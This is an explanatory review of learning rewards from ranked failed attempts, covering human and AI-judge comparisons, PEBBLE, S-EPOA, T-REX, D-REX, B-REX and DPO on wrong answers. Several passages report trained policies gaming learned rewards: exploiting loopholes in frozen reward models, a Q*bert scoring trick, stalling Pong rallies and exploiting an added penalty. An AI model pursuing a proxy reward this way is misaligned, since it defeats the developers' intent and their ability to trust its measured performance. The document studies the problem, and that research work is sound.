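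Evaluators also compared the work of two agents side by side, with the professional's version for reference. They said which was closer to something a client would accept and which had the higher overall quality, and could answer "equal" to either question. The second answer counted only if both agents had succeeded, so for nearly every pair the evaluators were deciding which failed attempt was closer to acceptable. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

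Mazeika and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The agents' scores ran from 411 to 509, and the gap of 98 points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-98/400}} \approx 64\%.$$

If the best and worst agents had been compared once on each of the 230 projects, with no ties, a 64% win rate would be about four standard errors above an even split. Comparisons could detect a difference that barely showed in pass rates. They also changed the order slightly, with ChatGPT agent fifth by pass rate and third by Elo score.

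The failures were easy enough to rank because they varied widely. In about 400 evaluations, 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these problems. If one agent delivers an empty file and another a complete but ugly floor plan, both fail, but an evaluator can tell at once which is closer to what the client wanted. Ten attempts by a single model may be more alike, so this result doesn't show that evaluators could rank those equally well.

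Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the professionals' score at 1,000 as a human baseline, and all six agents scored far below it. The exact gap is uncertain, however. The best agent scored 491 points lower than the professionals, which implies that it should match or beat them about 6% of the time, more than twice its measured rate of 2.5%.

### Why agreement is easy at the floor

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of pass/fail verdicts but only 56.9% of comparisons. When almost everything fails, evaluators can agree on most verdicts by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.9% of the work, without opening any files, would also agree 94.4% of the time. The evaluators may well have been careful, but their high agreement isn't evidence of that, or that pass/fail verdicts are more reliable than comparisons.

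Each comparison had three possible answers: a win for either output, or a tie. Two people guessing at random would agree 33% of the time and pick opposite winners 22% of the time. The evaluators picked opposite winners in 5.9% of cases. In most disagreements, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie. This is much less harmful to a reward model than a contradiction, because a tie weakens the signal without reversing it.

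A comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, and a pass/fail verdict took 11.4 minutes. Each comparison covered two agents' work, so it took less time per deliverable (8.7 minutes). A developer with a fixed budget would still get about a third fewer judgements from comparisons.

Pass/fail verdicts become more useful relative to comparisons as models improve. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. That is a difference of more than forty projects, which is easy to detect without comparisons. A pass/fail verdict can carry at most 0.17 bits of information when an agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, but up to 0.98 bits when it succeeds 41.3% of the time.

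### What AI judges can and can't separate

AI judges can also distinguish between answers that they score equally. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 of the values on its 100-point scale. In 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score. When the same judge compared both answers directly and could choose either one or a tie, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases.

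The judge's direct comparisons evidently reflected differences in quality that its scores did not. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, one answer was better according to the study's reference labels. The judge's direct comparisons were correct for 78.5% of these pairs. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the difference in quality was small to 94.1% where it was large.

These answers weren't especially poor. Most came from capable versions of the language model Llama, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. The study offers one hint about weaker answers. When several answers tied for the top score, the judge had to pick one at random. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the pick was on average 0.124 below the best answer when the judge's mean score for the answers was below 0.7, and 0.052 below it when the mean was above 0.9. A good way of breaking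 ties would therefore have helped more among the weaker answers.

Comparisons did worse in a stricter test, in which the judge had to find the best of four answers. It either scored each answer once or compared all six possible pairs. The study measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved:

| Judge | Prompts | Scoring each answer | Comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
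| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing also used at least twice as much text as scoring. An exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts favoured comparisons, which achieved 51.3% against 20.7% for scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's scores achieved about 21% in this large analysis and 80% in the small one, so the tests must have differed in more than the format of the judgements. Scoring has also beaten head-to-head judging when AI judges had to rank wrong answers. Comparisons may not suit a particular judge and task, so developers should test both formats on the kind of output their model produces.

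Averaging several scores from the judge is another way to break ties. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new winners were little better than random picks.

### When two failures look the same

A simulated robot that hasn't learned anything moves at random. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) pointed out that such a robot reaches few different positions and does nothing coherent, so people are likely to find clips of it hard to judge. A trainer can pick the better of two clips of a twitching robot only if one shows visibly more forward motion.

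In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. They labelled 60 pairs for each size of difference in total reward, then checked their choices against the simulation's built-in reward function. Their choices matched the reward function less often as the difference got smaller.

The researchers were better prepared than most raters would be, because they knew the tasks and their written instructions covered pairs in which both robots failed. For example, if neither of two walking robots was upright, they were to choose the one moving faster to the right. Under this rule, a robot sliding forward face down would beat one that had almost stood up. Such rules make rankings of failures more consistent, but someone has to decide in advance which kinds of partial success matter.

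People also declare more ties between language models of similar quality. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes for a winner. The median share of ties was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs in which the stronger model won no more than 60% of those votes. The correlation between the share of ties and the stronger model's lead was −0.575 across all pairs. Most of these models were competent, so the ties came from similarity rather than low quality, but a weak model's attempts can be just as similar to one another.

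Small differences also require many more judgements. To have a 90% chance of detecting that one side is better, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent votes for a winner, where *p* is the true win rate. The 64% win rate between the best and worst freelance agents would take about 140 votes, and a win rate of 55% would take about 1,050. Better evidence doesn't necessarily make the differences larger. On BigCodeArena, a site where voters can run the programs that models write, 41% of the model pairs that Lee examined had win rates between 40% and 60%.

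Raters need some way to report that they see no difference. If they have to choose, their answer is a coin toss, and the reward model treats it like any other preference. Over many judgements of the same pair the errors would cancel out, but developers often collect only one. PEBBLE counts a tie as half a win for each clip, which gives the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_2-r_1).$$

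The loss for a tie is smallest when the two predicted rewards are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together. The reward model learns that the clips are about equally good, but not how to improve either one. A tie also doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad, whereas an option such as "neither response is valid" does.

### Exploring before the first comparison

One remedy is to give raters more varied behaviour to look at. In PEBBLE, the robot practises before anyone gives it feedback. A program stores every state the robot has been in, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. For each new state *s*, it finds the *k*th most similar state in the store, $s^{(k)}$, and gives the robot a reward of

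$$\log \lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert.$$

The reward is high when the robot is far from anything it has done before. Reinforcement learning therefore trains it to try new movements, whether or not they relate to the task.

After 10,000 steps of this, a teacher starts comparing pairs of clips, and a reward model learns from the choices. The program uses the reward model to recalculate the reward for every stored experience, including the early exploration, so that old experiences don't keep rewards from an outdated model. The robot trains on the results, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

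With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well on three movement tasks as the same learning algorithm did with direct access to the true reward. The researchers also rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, this version performed worse than that algorithm did with the true reward. Because the two methods differed in several ways, the researchers added PEBBLE's components one at a time on a four-legged robot. Exploration made the robot learn faster and reach a higher final performance. Adding exploration to the older method also improved its results on the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker.

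The teacher in these tests was a program that read the true reward, so it never found two clips hard to tell apart. Exploration must therefore have helped in some way other than making clips easier to compare, most likely by teaching the reward model about a wider range of behaviour. The tests don't show whether people also judge such clips more accurately. Lee and colleagues did give feedback themselves to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 50 comparisons, and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg, using 200. Each took no more than an hour of human time. These were demonstrations, with no matching group of robots trained without exploration.

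### Pairing different behaviours

A robot can explore many states without doing anything a person would recognise as distinct, so Mu and colleagues first had it learn a collection of "skills". During practice, the robot received a code and earned a reward for behaving in a way that revealed which code it had received, so different codes came to produce different movements. The reward also favoured unfamiliar states, which kept the skills from being tiny variations of one movement.

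When it is time to ask for comparisons, the program generates many candidate pairs in which the two clips come from different skills. A small neural network estimates how much reward each skill earns under the current reward model. The program then gives each pair the score

$$(1+\text{difference between the skills})\times(1+\text{uncertainty about the winner}),$$

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher. A pair with maximum uncertainty but no difference between the skills scores 2. A pair that is halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the teacher sees that one first.

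Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher that made mistakes. If the full runs behind two clips differed in total reward by less than 30% of the robot's recent average, the teacher guessed. They compared their method with choosing pairs by uncertainty alone:

| Task | Pairs the teacher could tell apart, uncertainty alone | Pairs the teacher could tell apart, skills and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
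| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

Half of the teacher's guesses would be right by chance, so for the walker, the improvement from 24% to 46% raised the share of correct labels from about 62% to 73%. The gain was much smaller for the four-legged robot. In a small check with human labels, the researchers also found that the skill-based pairs were easier to judge.

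The method with better pairs also performed better. With 500 comparisons from the error-prone teacher, S-EPOA reached an average return of 444. SURF, a rival method, reached 404 with 500 comparisons and 438 with 1,000. The results varied a lot between runs, particularly for SURF. S-EPOA's robots also had far more practice before the first comparison, at least 500,000 steps compared with about 9,000 for SURF, so the choice of pairs can't explain the whole difference.

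The simulated teacher may also be unrealistically good at telling poor clips apart. Its threshold for detecting a difference is a percentage of the robot's recent average return, so when the robot earns almost nothing, the teacher can detect tiny differences. A person comparing two clips of a twitching robot doesn't have this advantage, so the problem may be worse for real raters than these figures suggest.

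With language models, a developer could pair outputs from different models or from different stages of training. In the study of AI judges, when two similar answers received different scores, the better one scored higher 67.6% of the time. When one answer was deliberately unhelpful, the better one scored higher 98.2% of the time. But a reward model may learn nothing new from pairs this easy.

### Choosing pairs by expected information

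The most useful pairs are ones that the rater can judge but the reward model can't predict. Ideally, a developer would choose the pairs whose answers would improve the policy most, but that is impractical to compute, so researchers use substitutes based on uncertainty. They train several reward models on the same comparisons and look at where their predictions differ.

The formula for the information in a rating works here too. If model *m* predicts that the first clip will win with probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the expected information from asking is

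$$I = h(\bar p)-\operatorname{average}\left[h(p_m)\right],$$

where *h* is again the uncertainty of a yes/no answer in bits. Suppose half the models give the first clip a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and the answer is worth 0.53 bits because it will show which models are closer to the truth. If every model predicts 50%, the average is the same, but the answer is worth nothing. The models already agree that the clips are equally good.

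PEBBLE normally chooses pairs whose predicted outcome is close to 50%, which doesn't separate these two cases. Choosing pairs on which the models disagree does, but Mu and colleagues showed that if all the models estimate each clip's total reward with the same amount of random error, they disagree most about pairs of equally good clips. This happens because the S-shaped curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability is steepest in the middle. If estimates of the difference vary by one point either way, the predictions range from 27% to 73% when the true difference is zero, but only from 95% to 99% when it is four. Choosing pairs by disagreement will therefore tend to send people the pairs they find hardest.

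Accounting for the rater's errors changes which pairs look valuable. Suppose the clips in the 90%/10% example are so similar that the rater reports the right winner only 60% of the time. The predicted answers become 58% and 42%, and the expected information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.02. If the models were instead split between 80% and 20% on a pair the rater could judge without error, the expected information would be 0.28 bits, about fifteen times as much. S-EPOA's scoring rule approximates this correction.

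Choosing pairs by uncertainty has shown mixed benefits. Lee and colleagues found that it beat random selection on the four-legged robot but did no better on the simpler walker and cheetah. Their simulated teacher made no mistakes on close pairs, so the method may do worse with people.

A more recent method, *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), searches all the robot's past behaviour for pairs of clips with high predicted reward as well as high uncertainty. The robot also plans its movements to seek out promising but uncertain behaviour, so that better pairs are available later. When the policy is weak, this concentrates the rater's effort on the most promising failures. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded earlier than competing methods in most cases. The labels again came from a program that read the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works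 with raters who have to guess when two clips look alike.

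## Can a reward learned from ranked failures guide a model beyond them?

If a rater ranks ten failures and a model learns to imitate the best one, the model still fails. A reward model can instead learn what distinguishes the better failures from the worse ones, and a policy trained on that reward can learn to produce more of it than any of the ten contained. In games and simulated robotics, policies trained this way have performed much better than the attempts that people or programs ranked, though some have overshot the goal or gone in the wrong direction.

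### The reward-learning loop

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for later work. The policy starts from scratch, and three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip in each pair, calls them equal or reports being unable to compare them.
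3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons so far, and its updated predictions go back to the policy.

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of these rewards as the clip's score. Because the model can score behaviour that nobody has watched, people had to judge less than 1% of what the policies did.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per comparison. The human results come from a single run per task. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. But on a four-legged robot, the human comparisons worked better,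 apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Beam Rider and Pong, policies trained on the program's comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never came that close. Training on human comparisons usually worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

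The driving game Enduro comes closest to the problem of a model whose every attempt fails. A player scores by passing other cars, which a policy that drives at random hardly ever does. A program that compares clips by score rates all scoreless clips as equal, so it can't tell which of them came closer to passing a car. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing cars. A policy trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the actual score with the same kind of algorithm. This was one run of one game, but in it people's rankings of failures provided information that the score did not.

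### Comparisons against perfect scores

People give more consistent comparisons than scores, and comparisons might also be easier for a reward model to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the comparisons with perfect scores. A program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and they trained the reward model to predict it by minimising the squared error.

On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores. On the Atari games, the two methods performed significantly differently, but neither was consistently better. The researchers suggest that scores were probably hard to predict in robotics because the rewards vary widely in size. They had clipped the Atari rewards, so the reward model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative.

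These scores had no floor, and their standard didn't drift, so the advantage on robots came from the learning method. That advantage may matter most for weak policies. Under squared error, a 10% mistake on a clip scored 500 adds 2,500 to the loss, while predicting 3 for a clip scored 1 adds only 4. Training on both clips therefore does little to make the reward model rank poor clips correctly.

### Learning from a fixed set of poor demonstrations

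When people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct the reward model as the policy changes. A harder test is to rank a fixed set of poor attempts once and see how far the policy gets without further feedback. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward model to the ranking and then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

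Suppose three clips show a robot stopping 1, 2 and 3 metres along a 10-metre track, and a rater prefers the longer distance in every pair. Let the reward be linear, so that a clip ending at position *x* scores *wx*. Two of the pairs differ by one metre and the third by two, so the total loss is

$$L(w) = -2\log\sigma(w)-\log\sigma(2w).$$

The loss is 2.08 when *w* is 0, 0.75 when it is 1 and 0.27 when it is 2, so training makes *w* positive. With any positive *w*, the learned reward increases to the right. A policy that maximises it therefore goes to the end of the track, at 10 metres, while a policy that copied the best demonstration would stop at 3 metres.

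T-REX applies the same idea with neural networks, which learn from thousands of pairs of fragments cut from the ranked demonstrations. To get demonstrations for three simulated robots that had to move forward, Brown and colleagues saved runs at regular points while training another policy, kept only the worst, and ranked them by true reward.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration (distance) | T-REX (distance) | Trained on the true reward (distance) |
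|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Cheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| One-legged hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Four-legged ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Four-legged ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The hopper went four times as far as in its best demonstration and nearly matched a policy trained on the true reward. The cheetah's result shows a limit of extrapolation. The cheetah crawled in its worst nine demonstrations, and the policy trained on them learned to crawl faster. The policy learned a near-optimal gait only from the better set, in which the cheetah had begun to move upright. The ant trained on 40 demonstrations did much worse than the best of them.

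Brown and colleagues tested the method on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations, or 66 possible pairs, per game. They ranked the demonstrations by true score, then repeated the test with rankings from paid online workers, taking the majority of six votes per pair.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Pairs people ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
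| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

The policies beat the best demonstration in seven games when the reward was learned from the true ranking, and in five when it was learned from the human ranking. These results come from the best of three training runs. In Space Invaders, the reward model gave its highest score to a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstration had cleared them all. The Q\*bert scores are less impressive than they look, because the policy found a repeatable trick for scoring points that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

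The demonstrations were poor but not complete failures. In Enduro, the policy that supplied them scored zero for its first 3,000 training updates. Ranking by score could not have separated runs from that period, so Brown and colleagues took demonstrations only from later updates.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

A program can also create a ranking by making a policy worse on purpose. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, in which a policy first learns to imitate a few unranked demonstrations. The program then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. T-REX fits a reward to that ranking.

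The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The cheetah reached a reward of 973 from a single demonstration with a reward of 188. However, the method needs demonstrations that are clearly better than random behaviour. If a policy already acts at random, adding noise can't make it worse, so the ranking is meaningless.

### Rankings against methods that trust the demonstrator

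Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers a reward by assuming that the demonstrator usually chose good actions. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared a Bayesian version of this approach with their own method, Bayesian REX (B-REX). Both consider many possible reward functions, but the older method favours those that make the demonstrations look nearly optimal, while B-REX favours those that explain the ranking.

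The test used 100 random 6×6 grids whose squares contained four kinds of feature, each with a hidden value. The poor demonstrations were random walks, which the researchers ranked by true reward. The table shows how much less reward the learned policy earned than the best possible one.

| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, poor demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
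| B-REX, ranked poor demonstrations | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Older method, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With 20 or more demonstrations, ranked random walks were as useful as optimal behaviour. More random walks didn't help the older method, which treated them as sensible choices. A variant that uses "good" and "bad" labels did better, but its smallest loss with 20 demonstrations was still 0.843. B-REX could also use the order within each group, which those labels don't record.

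Extrapolation was easy in the grid because a random walk crosses the same kinds of square as the best route. Ranking random walks can therefore reveal the value of each kind of square that route uses. But a weak model's failed proofs may contain nothing like the key step of a correct proof, in which case ranking them may not reveal that step's value.

### When bad-versus-worse differs from good-versus-bad

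A reward learned from ranked failures leads to success only if the features that distinguish better failures from worse ones also distinguish success from failure. Suppose the robot on the track should stop at a target 5 metres along, and its true reward is minus its distance from the target. The three demonstrations have true rewards of −4, −3 and −2, so the rater ranks them as before. The learned reward again sends the robot to 10 metres, where its true reward is −5, lower than in any of the demonstrations. More comparisons of the same three clips would not reveal the mistake.

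Pong, a simple version of table tennis, has the same structure. A very weak player loses each point quickly and a slightly better one keeps the ball in play for longer, so among poor games, long rallies tend to go with better results. But a good player has to win points. The T-REX reward favoured long games without a decisive result. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies. The D-REX policy scored −9.5, although its demonstrations averaged 3.7. Pong was the only game in which D-REX did no better than a reward of 1 for every moment of play.

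A similar mistake can occur even when the comparisons include successes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Almost all the attempts in the data approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. The reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons and ordered 97.6% of new test pairs correctly, but its policy succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead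 of getting the coin.

High accuracy on test pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, because the test pairs resemble the training data and the optimised policy's behaviour may not. Tien and colleagues also simulated a rater who skipped any pair in which both attempts fell below a threshold. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on error-free answers to every pair, but the policy trained with it performed far worse. Including comparisons between two poor attempts seems to have improved the reward model in a way that the test did not measure.

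Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition under which extrapolation must succeed. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the trained policy beats the average demonstration whenever

$$J^*-J_D > \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the expected total reward of the best possible policy and $J_D$ is the demonstrations' average. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation. The discount factor γ sets how much less later rewards count.

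Suppose γ is 0.99 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no total can exceed 100. If the best policy earns 90 and the demonstrations average 10, the largest error must be below 0.4, even with $\epsilon_\Phi$ at zero. If the demonstrations average 85, it must be below 0.025. Poor demonstrations allow a larger error, but they also make errors more likely, because the limit applies even in situations that no demonstration reached. The guarantee is also modest for a model that only fails, since a policy can do better than the average failure and still fail.

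The same paper shows that, for such rewards, each randomly chosen comparison is expected to rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so seven would eliminate 99%. But comparisons between similar failures are far from random. On the track, all three rule out the same candidates, those with negative *w*.

### Correcting the reward with fresh comparisons

The robot's overshoot to 10 metres gives the rater a new clip to compare with the one that ended at 3 metres, and the rater will prefer the 3-metre clip. A straight-line reward can't fit both this preference and the earlier ones, but a reward with a squared term can, because it can rise to a peak and then fall. If the curve is symmetric, the position nearer the peak gets the higher reward. The earlier preference for 3 metres over 2 therefore puts the peak beyond 2.5 metres, and the new preference puts it below 6.5. If the policy next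 tries 4.5 metres and the rater prefers that to 3, the peak must lie between 3.75 and 6.5 metres.

In a test of B-REX on the game Breakout, adding two ranked games helped correct the learned reward. After learning from 12 demonstrations, the method predicted an average total reward of 41.2 for a policy that never released the ball, compared with 13.9 for one that scored about 41 points. Longer games tended to have higher scores in the demonstrations, and a game can last a very long time if the ball is never released. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one game by the idle policy, ranked below all the demonstrations, and one by a strong policy, ranked above them. The prediction for the idle policy fell to −5.0, while the strong policy's rose from 98.2 to 606.8.

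Before the correction, the candidate rewards disagreed widely about the strong policy, which actually scored 401 points. Their pessimistic estimate for it (the 5th percentile) was −370, lower than the idle policy's 1.0. Disagreement can be a sign that a policy is behaving in unfamiliar ways, but someone still has to look at the behaviour to learn whether it is good or bad.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three of nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback. These policies had found loopholes in the frozen reward, so their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. With continuing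 feedback, raters could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and the researchers found no persistent exploitation.

Fresh comparisons can't help if the policy never does anything new. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye both require long exploration before the first reward, and without human demonstrations, the policies in these games made no progress from comparisons. Raters tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, much as the Enduro raters had favoured progress towards passing cars. But the learned reward trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Reaching a door in a maze may lead nowhere without the key, unlike approaching a car in Enduro, which usually leads to passing it.

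Developers could instead penalise a policy for leaving the range of behaviour in the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues tried one such penalty, and the policy performed even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty too.

### Recent work on robots

Learning from human comparisons now works for manoeuvres that are hard to describe in a formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly repeated vertical loops from 1,000 comparisons by one person. Labelling and training took 4 hours and 43 minutes, after an initial period of exploration without feedback. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone.

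Their method trains several reward models and adds a bonus where their predictions differ, which steers the policy towards behaviour that the next comparisons can clarify. When a program made the comparisons, the method reached 88% of the reward of a policy trained directly on a hand-written formula, compared with 55% for a standard method. Results varied widely between the three runs of each method, and policies often got stuck after an initial half-flip. The person who designed the formula also compared attempts, and their choices matched it in only 60.7% of the pairs in which they picked a winner. A formula for partial progress can therefore also rank attempts wrongly, which is a reason to have people compare them.

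Another remedy for wrong extrapolation is to show the reward model what success looks like. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. In expert recordings, every frame has a progress label, and the labels rise steadily to 1 at the end, which gives the model a fixed reference point. Failed attempts often have no such labels, because progress in them can go up and down. The model learns from those attempts through comparisons built by a program, which might rank a success above a failure at the same task. The program also reverses part of a successful recording and ranks the result below the original, to teach the model that undoing progress is bad.

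Across several uses of the reward model, including reinforcement learning, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best competing method. However, the training doesn't pair two unlabelled failures at the same task, so it relies on successes to show what counts as progress. On the 10-metre track, one recording of a robot stopping at the target would be enough to show this. A developer whose model has never succeeded has to get that recording from a person or another robot.

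## Can a language model improve by preferring a weak answer to a weaker one?

Policies trained with T-REX outperformed the failed attempts they learned from, and preference tuning can do something similar for language models. Models have improved after training on pairs of wrong answers and on pairs of answers from weaker models. However, most of these models were already fairly good at the tasks, and the gains are less reliable for models that nearly always fail.

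### Ranking wrong answers

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested what happens when a developer has no correct answers at all. Three language models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) answered each question ten times, and the researchers discarded every correct answer. The "8B" means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They used four tasks on which a program can estimate how wrong an answer is:

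- In fact puzzles, the model fills three blanks in a set of linked facts. The measure is the share of blanks it fills correctly.
- In shortest-path problems, the model looks for the shortest route between two points in a network. The measure runs from 1 for the shortest route to 0 for the longest. If those have lengths of 5 and 15, a route of length 8 scores 0.7 and a route of length 11 scores 0.4.
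- In biographies, the measure is the share of stated facts that Wikipedia passages support. The researchers counted a biography as correct if this share was above 90%.
- In commonsense questions, the model picks one of several options, and a separate model estimates how plausible the chosen option is.

Yao and colleagues then tried five ways of picking the less wrong of two answers without these measures:

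| Which answer to prefer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The longer one | 47.4% |
| The one that came up more often in the ten attempts | 55.4% |
| The one an AI judge chose in a head-to-head comparison | 56.4% |
| The one a model considered more probable | 56.6% |
| The one an AI judge scored higher from 0 to 5 | 61.9% |

For the scores, the researchers gave the judge five answers to the same question in one prompt, which let it compare them. For the comparisons, they gave it each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdict changed. GPT-4o was the best single judge. Its scores picked the less wrong answer 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

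Scoring looks better than head-to-head comparison partly because it skipped more of the hard cases. The scoring results use only the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps. When the widest 50% were used, the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores fell to 64.1%. Its head-to-head verdicts were 62.4% accurate and stayed the same about 60% of the time when the order of the answers was changed, so the two methods were nearly equal when they kept similar shares of the pairs. When all pairs were kept, the scores were only 39.3% accurate, because GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same score and a tie counted as an error. Still, wrong answers are easy to produce, so a developer can discard nine pairs in ten.

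The judges did worst on the comparisons that would matter most for improving a weak model. In the fact puzzles, they preferred an answer with one correct blank to an answer with none only 46.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but they were right 69.6% of the time when the answers differed by three blanks. On harder graph problems and chess puzzles, head-to-head comparisons were more accurate than scores, at 58.5% against 55.0%. GPT-4o was about a fifth less accurate when judging its own wrong answers than when judging those of the other two models.

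### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. They made eight versions, which differed in how they ranked the answers and in whether the answers came from Llama alone or from all three models. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average.

| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong, average of eight versions | Wrong over wrong, best version | Right over wrong |
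|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact puzzles | 55.5% | 58.7% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense | 66.9% | 68.3% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.9% | not tested |

The best wrong-over-wrong version used answers from all three models and the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps between GPT-4o's scores. It raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points on the three tasks where the researchers also tried training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Those pairs, also drawn from all three models, raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points.

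Llama could already solve more than half of the fact puzzles and two-thirds of the commonsense questions. The researchers removed its correct answers from the training data, but the model could still produce them, so training on its mistakes may have helped it use abilities it already had.

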